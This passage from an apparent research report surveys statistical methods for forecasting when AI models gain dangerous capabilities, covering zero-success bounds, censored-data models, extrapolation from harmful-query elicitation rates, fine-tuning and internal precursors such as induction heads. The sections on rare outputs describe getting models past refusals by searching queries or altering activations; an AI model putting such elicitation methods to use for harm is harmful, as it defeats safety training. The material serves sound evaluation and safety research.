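One possible explanation is that the tiers mix challenges of very different difficulty. If 15% of the Medium challenges were simple and the rest almost impossible, models of very different ability would all score about 15%. Another explanation is that Astra improved mainly at skills that the Easy challenges require. Irregular could distinguish between these explanations by using results from more models to estimate the difficulty of each challenge. It advises against reading much into any single predicted score.

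These figures are very weak evidence of when a model will solve an Elite challenge. If Elite is 5 logits above Astra, which is a guess, reaching a 50% success rate would take about two more improvements the size of the one on the Easy tier, or nearly six the size of the one on the Medium tier. A zero is also weaker evidence if the tier has few challenges, and Irregular's results do not include the number of Elite challenges. The company does record partial progress, such as an agent finding a real flaw without reaching the objective, and this may be the only evidence of how close a model is on a tier with no successes.

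Difficulty on this benchmark also changes over time. Some challenges get harder as software companies patch flaws, and others get easier as researchers publish new techniques. Irregular notes that an attack which once required Elite skill can become routine when the tools for it exist. A model could then pass an Elite challenge without being more able than its predecessor. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, so a forecaster who wants to track ability over a long period has to keep rerunning the older models.

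## The view that a zero supports only an upper bound

An evaluator can calculate an upper bound on a model's success rate from the number of failed attempts alone, without using easier tasks or a theory of how abilities develop. This works even if the evaluator doubts every estimate of how far the model is from success.

### Zero successes in *n* attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

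*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 26%. A model with a higher success rate would have more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When the number of attempts *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for a small success rate *p*.

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
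|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Low limits are expensive, since showing that a success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. It does not mean that this model's success rate has a 95% chance of being below 26%, because that claim would require a prior. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, then after ten failures there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 24%, and the expected rate is 8%.

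A thousand failures in testing are also weak evidence about what will happen in a million attempts by users after release. If the true success rate is at the upper limit for *n* failures, even another *n* attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Under the prior just described, the chance of at least one success in those attempts is a little under half.

The upper bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled. A hundred failed attempts at one task give an upper bound on the model's success rate on that task. If the model instead fails one attempt at each of a hundred randomly chosen tasks, the bound is on its average success rate across the full set they were drawn from, and it might still succeed every time on 2% of the tasks in that set.

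### When a zero is a censored observation

Repeated pass-or-fail attempts are binomial data, and the result is fully observed because the evaluator knows that the model succeeded in none of *n* attempts. By contrast, an observation is censored if the evaluator knows only that some quantity lies beyond a limit. This applies to an underlying score too low for the test to register, the number of attempts a model would need for its first success, and an onset date that falls between two tested models.

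For scores with a detection limit, economists have long used the Tobit model, which James Tobin devised in 1958 to study spending on durable goods, because most poorer households spent nothing on them in a given year. Jacobson and Zou (2023), in *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood*, apply it to blood tests that cannot detect HIV below a known concentration. The model assumes an underlying score *y*\* = *a* + *bx* + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The recorded score *y* equals *y*\* if that is above the floor *c*, and equals *c* otherwise. In an AI test, *x* might be the logarithm of training compute. The likelihood, which is the probability of the data for given values of *a*, *b* and σ, is a product with one factor for each model tested:

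- for a score above the floor, (1/σ) φ((*y* − *a* − *bx*)/σ)
- for a score at the floor, Φ((*c* − *a* − *bx*)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. A score at the floor is treated only as evidence that the underlying score was at or below the floor. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) compares this approach with the common alternatives of ordinary regression, which gives biased estimates on censored data, and logistic regression, which reduces each score to a pass or fail and discards the rest.

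The Tobit model suits a score with many possible values, such as partial credit on a long task. For a success rate, an evaluator should use the binomial likelihood with the actual number of attempts, because a model that sometimes succeeds can still fail every attempt by chance.

The following made-up series shows what goes wrong when a forecaster treats zeros as measurements. The underlying score rises by 10 points with each model:

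| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying score | −25 | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Recorded score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

An ordinary straight-line fit to the recorded scores has a slope of 5 points per model, half the true slope of 10. It predicts that the seventh model will score 25, the same as the sixth, when the true trend gives 35. If the capability becomes dangerous at a score of 50, the fit predicts that this will happen at the twelfth model instead of the ninth. A Tobit line only has to stay below zero for the first three models, so it can pass through the other three scores and recover the true slope.

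Leaving out the zeros would also work here, but only because the example has no noise. In real data, a model with an underlying score just below zero would be included only if noise raised its measured score above zero. This would make the early models look better than they were and the trend look flatter.

*Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) measured the same bias in 10,000 simulated series of product demand with a cap on recorded values. Demand averaged 100. With the cap at 120, ordinary forecasts were 1.6 too low on average, while Tobit forecasts, which allow for censoring, were off by 0.1. With the cap at 90, the ordinary method's prediction intervals were badly wrong, but the Tobit method still tracked the true average because some values were below the cap.

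With fewer scores above the floor, the Tobit model can determine much less. After four models, the record in the example is 0, 0, 0, 5. Any line that passes through the last score with a slope of at least 5 fits perfectly, so the forecaster has a minimum rate of improvement but no maximum. After three models, even the minimum is gone:

| Underlying ability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
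|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −25 | −15 | −5 | 5 |
| Flat | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Falling | −5 | −15 | −25 | −35 |

All three rows produce the record 0, 0, 0, but only the first leads to a success. For any slope, a low enough line makes three zeros as probable as desired, so the forecaster cannot use the data to choose between slopes, and more zeros would not help. Teshima, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Clipped Matrix Completion*, reach a similar conclusion about tables of data in which high values have been cut off at a limit. Their method can often restore the missing values from related entries that are below the limit, but it cannot do so if every entry is at the limit, however much data there is.

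Plotting upper limits instead of zeros can create a trend where none exists. If evaluators test one model 10 times, a second 100 times and a third 1,000 times, and every attempt fails, the limits fall from 26% to 3% to 0.3%. The chart would seem to show models getting worse, when only the amount of testing has changed.

### Waiting for the first success

An evaluator can also treat the number of attempts before the first success as a waiting time, *T*. After *n* failures, the evaluator knows only that *T* is greater than *n*. This is called right-censoring, and it also occurs when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis deals with it through the hazard *h*(*t*), the chance of success on attempt *t* if all earlier attempts have failed. A first success on attempt *t* contributes

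*h*(*t*) × (1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t* − 1))

to the likelihood, and a run of *n* failures contributes

(1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*n*)).

If the hazard is always *p*, the second expression is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the upper limit is the same as before. Survival analysis is useful when the hazard changes, for example because an agent learns from its failures. Ten failures may then be weak evidence about the eleventh attempt.

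The same mathematics can describe how success declines with the length of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and an agent with a 2-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task with probability 0.5 to the power 16, or 0.0015%. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses found that this chance of failure per minute, called the hazard, declines as the task goes on. They fitted the curve exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), in which *t* is the task's length, *s* sets the time scale and κ is 1 for a constant hazard. For the leading models, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9. An agent with a 2-hour horizon would then complete a 32-hour task 2.6% of the time if κ were 0.6, and 0.02% of the time if it were 0.9.

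The forecast for an unsolved task therefore varies more than a thousandfold depending on the assumed curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* adds that results from many different tasks cannot show whether the hazard declines within a task. If some long tasks are easy and others very hard, the average success rate falls slowly even if the hazard on every task is constant. A forecast of 2.6% might then be right for the average 32-hour task but far too high for the dangerous one.

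Onset dates are interval-censored. If a model tested in January fails and one tested in July succeeds, the onset fell between those tests. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the onset comes by time *t*. An onset between times *L* and *R* contributes *F*(*R*) − *F*(*L*) to the likelihood, and a capability that has not arrived by *L* contributes 1 − *F*(*L*).

Methods for censored data could help a forecaster estimate lead times. Suppose a warning sign appeared for four earlier capabilities, and evaluators then tested models every six months. One capability arrived within six months, two arrived between six and twelve months, and the fourth had not arrived after twelve. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution and *q* is the chance of waiting more than six months, the likelihood is *q*⁴(1 − *q*)³. It is highest at *q* = 4/7, which implies an average wait of 10.7 months. An analyst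 who left out the fourth capability and used the midpoint of each interval for the others would get 7 months. Treating the fourth wait as censored, meaning known only to exceed twelve months, also avoids deciding too soon whether the warning was a false alarm or just early. But an exponential distribution assumes that every capability eventually arrives, so the forecaster would need to add a chance that some never do.

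No published study appears to have used Tobit, survival or interval-censored models to forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive. Researchers have, however, used survival analysis to study how existing language models behave. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) used 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models to estimate when a model would contradict itself. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) modelled the step at which an agent ended an exercise by making a claim, and treated agents that had not done so by step 20 as censored.

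### A lower bound on the time to an unsafe output

The closest application to an all-zero safety record is *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), which is about how many responses a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. If one response in a million is unsafe, an evaluator will see only safe responses within any reasonable budget. Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on the number of responses before the first unsafe one, designed to hold for 90% of prompts.

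Davidov and colleagues first train a regression model on prompts they have sampled many times. For a new prompt, it predicts how many responses it takes for the chance of an unsafe one to reach, say, 10%. These predictions may be wrong, so they check them on a separate set of prompts. They set a sampling limit for each prompt before seeing any responses, then count how often an unsafe response appears earlier than predicted.

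This check can include only prompts that the researchers sampled enough, so they give more weight to the included prompts that were less likely to be sampled that much. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance counts four times. They then adjust the predictions until an estimated 10% or fewer fail.

Their main contribution is a way to divide the sampling budget among prompts. Each prompt gets either all the responses it needs or none, because stopping partway would waste the samples. They choose selection probabilities that keep the average weight as low as the budget allows. Each probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses needed, capped at 100%. A prompt that needs 400 responses is half as likely to be selected as one that needs 100, so on average it uses twice as much of the budget.

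Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences, each cut in half for a language model to complete. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier flagged the toxic ones. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget, and they rose as the budget grew, which made them more informative. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave bounds that failed too often when the budget was small.

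The 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts, so an evaluator who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds cannot assume that 90% of those bounds will hold. The guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble the ones used for calibration, and it depends on which outputs the classifier labels toxic.

The method has a more basic limitation for a capability that no model has yet shown. It can set bounds for prompts with only safe responses because the regression model learned from other prompts that did produce toxic ones. If every response to every prompt had been safe, none of the predictions would have failed the check and the bound would have risen to the sampling limit, so the evaluator would learn only how much sampling had been done.

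### Extrapolating from the most effective queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict a model's behaviour over many more queries than evaluators have tested. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given harmful output. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries will usually be higher than the highest among 1,000, and Jones and colleagues forecast by how much.

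They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the theory implies that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, this means

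−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* *n*^(−*c*),

where *A* and *c* are positive constants. It is the same kind of curve that researchers have used to predict pass rates from model size, with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters.

Suppose, for example, that −ln *Q* is 12 for the top query in 100 and 8 for the top query in 1,000. It falls by a third with every tenfold increase:

| Queries | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability of the top query |
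|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 2.9% |

An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful output. The forecast would still be that someone with 100,000 queries could find one that elicits it about 3% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals. They ran the queries on two Claude models and their base models, which had not been through safety training. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, such as a sentence on how to make chlorine gas. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores.

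Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the tested combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

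Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to real use. They sampled complete responses and checked whether a key term appeared, instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half of the time. The method needed some successes, so when fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced the key term in 100 responses, they raised the number of responses to 500.

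These results are good evidence that evaluators can forecast rare outputs of a model they already have, but weaker evidence that they can forecast capabilities. Claude presumably already knew how to make chlorine gas and had learned to refuse, so the forecasts were about how often the refusals would fail. Jones and colleagues also used the same model and the same source of queries for testing and deployment, so they did not forecast what a later model would do.

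Estimating small elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration with importance sampling. This needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as brute force. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that extreme-value forecasts of their worst behaviour are more accurate.

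Importance sampling depends on having an altered model that succeeds more often in the same ways as the original. For harmful requests, weakening the refusals is enough. If a model lacks the skill to write a working exploit, weakening its refusals will not create any successes to reweight.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

A model with a low success rate may still solve a task if it can try many times. For a task with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a set of tasks, pass@*k* is the average of these chances, so it depends on how success rates are distributed across the tasks.

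A model might have a success rate of 0.1% on every task in one set of 100, and a rate of 10% on one task and zero on the rest in another set of 100. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each task should expect one success in total in either set. With 1,000 attempts per task, however, the model would solve about 63 tasks in the first set and one in the second.

Earlier researchers often extrapolated pass@*k* by fitting a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this often fails. The points on the graph all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The points may also follow a straight line only at values of *k* larger than the evaluator has reached. Some of the lines fitted in the paper implied that models would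 solve more than 100% of the problems.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a model has succeeded *s* times in *b* attempts at a task, the likelihood is proportional to

B(α + *s*, β + *b* − *s*) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. They choose the α and β that make the results for all tasks together most probable. Pass@*k* is then 1 − B(α, β + *k*)/B(α, β). They also spend more of the budget on hard tasks, by always choosing the task with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. At high *k*, the easy tasks are nearly certain to be solved, so the forecast depends mainly on the lowest success rates.

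They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. The method predicted pass@*k* for *k* up to 1,000 from small samples of those attempts, and it was more accurate than the earlier methods.

A single task with no successes is not a problem, because the other tasks indicate how common low success rates are. But if the model fails every attempt at every task, the likelihood is highest when the whole distribution of success rates shrinks to zero. The fitted curve then predicts that the model will never succeed, however many attempts it makes. Evaluators should not treat this as a forecast, because such a record supports only an upper limit on the success rate, calculated from the number of failures.

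Kazdan and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, so their method does not apply to agents that revise their approach after a failure. They had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not test the method on success rates below about one in 10,000. PassUntil, which samples until a model succeeds, has a similar limit.

### What a failed attempt erases

For a long task, the risk from repeated attempts also depends on whether an agent has to start again after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how much this matters for an all-zero record, using results from Google DeepMind's 2024 tests. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. DeepMind's researchers estimated that a single complete run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success, but made no claim about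 repeated attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make before we could no longer conclude from its record, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If the success rate on each of the four milestones is 8.8%, the probability of forty failures in a row is 2.5% (0.912^40 ≈ 0.025). Assuming the four rates are equal, the record therefore cannot rule out rates up to 8.8%.

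If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts, such a run could start at *B* − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation, which also covers unequal success rates, raises the number of attempts to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a limit of only ten attempts.

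More testing widens the gap. The following figures use the simpler calculation for the case in which failures erase all progress:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts covered if failures erase progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests halves the upper bound on the success rate at each milestone. When the agent loses its progress, this cuts the upper bound on the chance of four successes in a row by a factor of about 16, so the agent could make about 16 times as many attempts at the same risk. When the agent keeps its progress, it could make only about twice as many. To guarantee a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests in the first case and 16 million in the second.

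Real agents may often be closer to the second case. An agent can save its files, and a person using it can keep a copy of any promising state. An intruder may keep access to one machine while trying to reach the next, but a failed attempt could alert the defenders and send the intruder back to the start.

All of these guarantees require every milestone to be necessary. They also rest on the untested assumption that the agent does at least as well from the prepared states as it would in real use.

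The assumption has to hold after every possible sequence of earlier attempts, not just on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both if a hidden factor is present and neither if it is absent. The factor is present in 5% of campaigns. Tests that each start a fresh campaign would show a 5% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying the rates gives a 0.25% chance of completing the task in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%, because an agent that passes the first milestone always passes the second. An agent that learns from its failures would also break the assumption.

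### From today's model to the next

An upper bound can show that the onset has not yet happened. If onset is defined as success in half of all attempts, five failures in a row are enough, since a model at that level would fail all five only 3% of the time. This narrows the interval in which the onset can occur, but it gives no lead time, because the next model tested could succeed.

Using the limit as a warning would not work well either. Suppose evaluators raise the alarm unless they can show that the success rate is below 1%. This takes 299 failures, so any model tested fewer times would set off the alarm, including models with no chance of success. The rate of false alarms would depend mainly on the testing budget.

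To say anything about the next model, an evaluator has to assume a limit on how much a model can improve from one generation to the next. On the easiest tier of Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about ten times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If no new model improves its odds on the dangerous task by more than that, the limits become:

| Failures in a row today | Upper limit for today's model | Upper limit for the next model |
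|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.9% |

If the odds of success rise at most tenfold from one model to the next, a thousand failures would make it unlikely that the next model reaches a 50% success rate, but ten failures would not. The tenfold limit, however, comes from tasks that the older model could sometimes do. If today's model always fails because it lacks one necessary skill, its odds are zero, and a successor that acquires the skill will exceed the limit. A better scaffold could have the same effect without a new model.

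## The view that warning comes from fine-tuning or from inside the model

Failed attempts can put an upper limit on a model's success rate, but they don't show when the model will start to succeed. The model's outputs may not contain that information. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that all learned to continue repeated text. Each showed faint signs of the skill before its onset, but the timing of these signs did not correlate with the timing of the onset (rank correlation −0.03). If dangerous capabilities behave the same way, evaluators have to either bring the onset forward by training the model on the task or look inside the network for changes that precede it.

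### Bringing the onset forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models begin to succeed at it, and that with more training examples, even weaker models succeed. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to estimate where success would begin without fine-tuning.

They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss scored about equally well. They assume that accuracy stays at a floor *B* until the loss *L* falls to the onset *E*, then rises in a straight line:

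accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Fine-tuning on *D* examples changes the onset according to what they call an emergence law:

*E*(*D*) = *k* (ln *D*)^α + *C*.

To fit the law, Snell and colleagues fine-tune several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during its training) on different numbers of examples. They estimate *A*, *B*, *k*, α and *C* from all the results at once. For the forecast, they set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, such as five. With made-up values of 0.01 for *k*, 2 for α and 1.8 for *C*, the law gives:

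| Examples | Loss at the onset |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.38 |
| 500 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 2.01 |
| 5 (in the prompt, no fine-tuning) | 1.83 |

An evaluator whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the first three onsets and forecast the fourth.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the smallest model stayed at or near the floor on four benchmarks, while the other two rose above it before their training ended. The researchers fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model and compared the forecasts with the points where the larger models rose above the floor. They then removed the latest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

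| Benchmark | Error with all checkpoints (in loss) | Longest lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if its error in loss was below 0.1, which is a generous standard. In the LLaMA 2 family, the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ in loss by 0.1. They were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger took about 2.6 times the compute. If OpenLLaMA's loss falls at a similar rate, a forecast could count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the whole lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA.

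The 90% intervals were also too narrow, and missed the true onset on MMLU and CoLA even when the forecasts used all the checkpoints. On CoLA, the capability arrived in weaker models than any in the interval, so a forecaster who relied on the interval would have warned too late. Small changes in the data could also make the forecasts much less accurate. On MMLU, the error was 0.08 without the last two checkpoints, 0.66 without the last three and 2.3 without the last four. On CommonsenseQA, fitting the law to one random sample of training examples at each size gave an error of 0.04, and fitting it to another gave 1.56.

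The experiment could not show how often the method raises false alarms, because all four capabilities had already appeared in larger models. The law also forecasts only when scores will rise above the floor. Forecasting when a model will succeed in half of its attempts also requires the slope *A*, and Snell and colleagues did not aim to predict accurately how scores rise after the onset.

They made one forecast for models larger than any they had. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters each solved under 0.2% of problems. The emergence law put the onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second method of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider interval of 225 to 830 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

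Changing the training data can invalidate the law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models with equal pre-training loss have equal capabilities as long as the pre-training data stays the same. OpenLLaMA's second version, trained on different text from the first, reached the onset on MMLU at a loss of 2.32 on a common test set, compared with 2.23 for the first version. Snell and colleagues correctly forecast which version would reach it at the higher loss, but they had to fit a separate law to each.

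### Training data for a dangerous task

For each benchmark, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned between six and nine checkpoints on many subsets of the data, although three well-spaced checkpoints were sometimes enough for an accurate forecast. The smallest useful subsets often had a few hundred examples, and removing them from the fit sometimes ruined the forecast. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and evaluated on a separate set.

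For a dangerous task, someone would have to write or collect the fine-tuning examples. A few hundred working attacks on industrial control systems, and any models trained on them, would be useful to an attacker. If nobody has ever done the task, there may be no correct examples to collect. Evaluators can train on a harmless proxy instead, but the forecast then applies to the proxy rather than the dangerous task.

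OpenAI has fine-tuned a model for dangerous skills, but its aim was to measure that model's abilities rather than forecast a later model's. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For security, they used capture-the-flag exercises. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached OpenAI's "High" level in either field.

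Reinforcement learning can reduce the need for worked solutions, but a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from unless the evaluator rewards partial progress or includes easier tasks.

It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the onset. On MMLU, putting five examples in the prompt instead of none had almost no effect. Prefix tuning, which trains a short added input and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, had almost none either. Changing the parameters did move the onset, even with a method that makes only a very restricted change to each layer. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that was coming anyway or brings out an ability the model already had. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* interprets their result as a sign that small models may have the capacity for a task but see too little of it in their training data.

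If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a dangerous skill, anyone who has those examples and the model's weights can use the skill now. For a model with public weights, success after fine-tuning would then mean that the dangerous capability is already available, so it would give no advance warning.

### Hidden progress

Researchers who look inside the network hope to see a capability forming while the score is still flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a simple puzzle. A network receives a string of bits, for example 50, and has to predict whether the number of ones in three hidden positions is odd or even. Knowing two of the three positions is no better than knowing none, so accuracy stays near 50% for most of training and then rises quickly to 100%.

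Barak and colleagues show that, in the cases they could analyse, the training signal is slightly stronger for the hidden positions from the beginning, and training gradually amplifies the difference. They call this hidden progress. One sign of it is that the largest change in any of the network's weights since the start grew throughout the flat period. If the network were finding the answer by luck, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The researchers also prove that, for a simplified network and at least three hidden positions, the share of training time spent with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

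Induction heads are a better-known example, found in language models. They are a type of attention head, a component that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies how they continue repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and makes the word that followed it, "sat", more likely. This depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token information about the one before it, so a standard model with only one layer can't form induction heads.

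Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, models suddenly get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models improved in the same way. Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of the improvement, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

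Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a developer can predict this onset before training starts. If *B* is the number of text sequences in each training step and *C* is their length in tokens, induction heads form after about

*e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

steps. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But Aoyama and colleagues got the constants by fitting the formula to runs in which the heads had already formed, so nobody could write such a formula for a capability that has never appeared.

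### Forecasting an onset from its precursor

Howe used the previous-token head as a precursor to forecast the onset of induction in each training run separately. The scoring rules were stricter than in earlier research on warning signs. A forecasting rule could raise only one alarm per run, and an alarm after the onset received no credit. Howe set thresholds on one group of runs and tested them on another, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the runs where the capability never appeared.

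A run without the capability may simply have stopped too early, in which case an alarm could have been right. Howe therefore built runs in which the capability, induction, could not form. Ten models were trained on text without any repetition, so induction would not have helped them predict it, and five had only one layer.

The 30 ordinary models had two layers and the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They learned an artificial language, and the onset came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's rule raised the alarm when the previous-token score of any head in the first layer reached 0.10. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the onset, about 15% of training. The alarms came in almost the same order as the onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

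A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation, with a threshold that Howe chose in hindsight to give it the best chance. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and it was 25 steps late in at least one run, so it detected the onset as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the rules by correlation alone and acknowledges that this was a mistake.

To forecast a range instead of a single step, Howe measured the forecast errors in 15 of the runs and made the interval wide enough to cover about 90% of them. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the onset in all of the other 15 runs. A forecaster who knew only the range of onsets could have predicted step 6,525 for every run and never been wrong by more than 875 steps. The precursor reduced that error to about 150 steps, improving a forecast that was already fairly good.

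Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It correctly forecast the onset in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. However, halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long. Halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect, so a forecast that assumed a fixed lead of 975 steps would have failed in those runs.

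The ratio between the two times was more stable. Over 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84% of the way to the onset. An alarm at step 10,000 would therefore mean an onset at about step 11,900, with an interval from 11,100 to 13,600. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, then tested it on five new runs with another learning rate, and all five onsets fell inside the interval. Nobody has explained the ratio, so it may differ for another capability.

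### The trap language

In the first language, the previous-token head was useful only for induction, so it never formed in models trained on text without repetition. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps prediction even when nothing repeats. In this language the head formed because it was useful without induction, and the simple rule raised a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs.

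A combined rule that also requires slight copying skill at the same moment raised no false alarms. In the ten runs where induction emerged, the rule's alarms came in the same order as the onsets, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, since slight copying skill also set off premature alarms in two of those ten runs.

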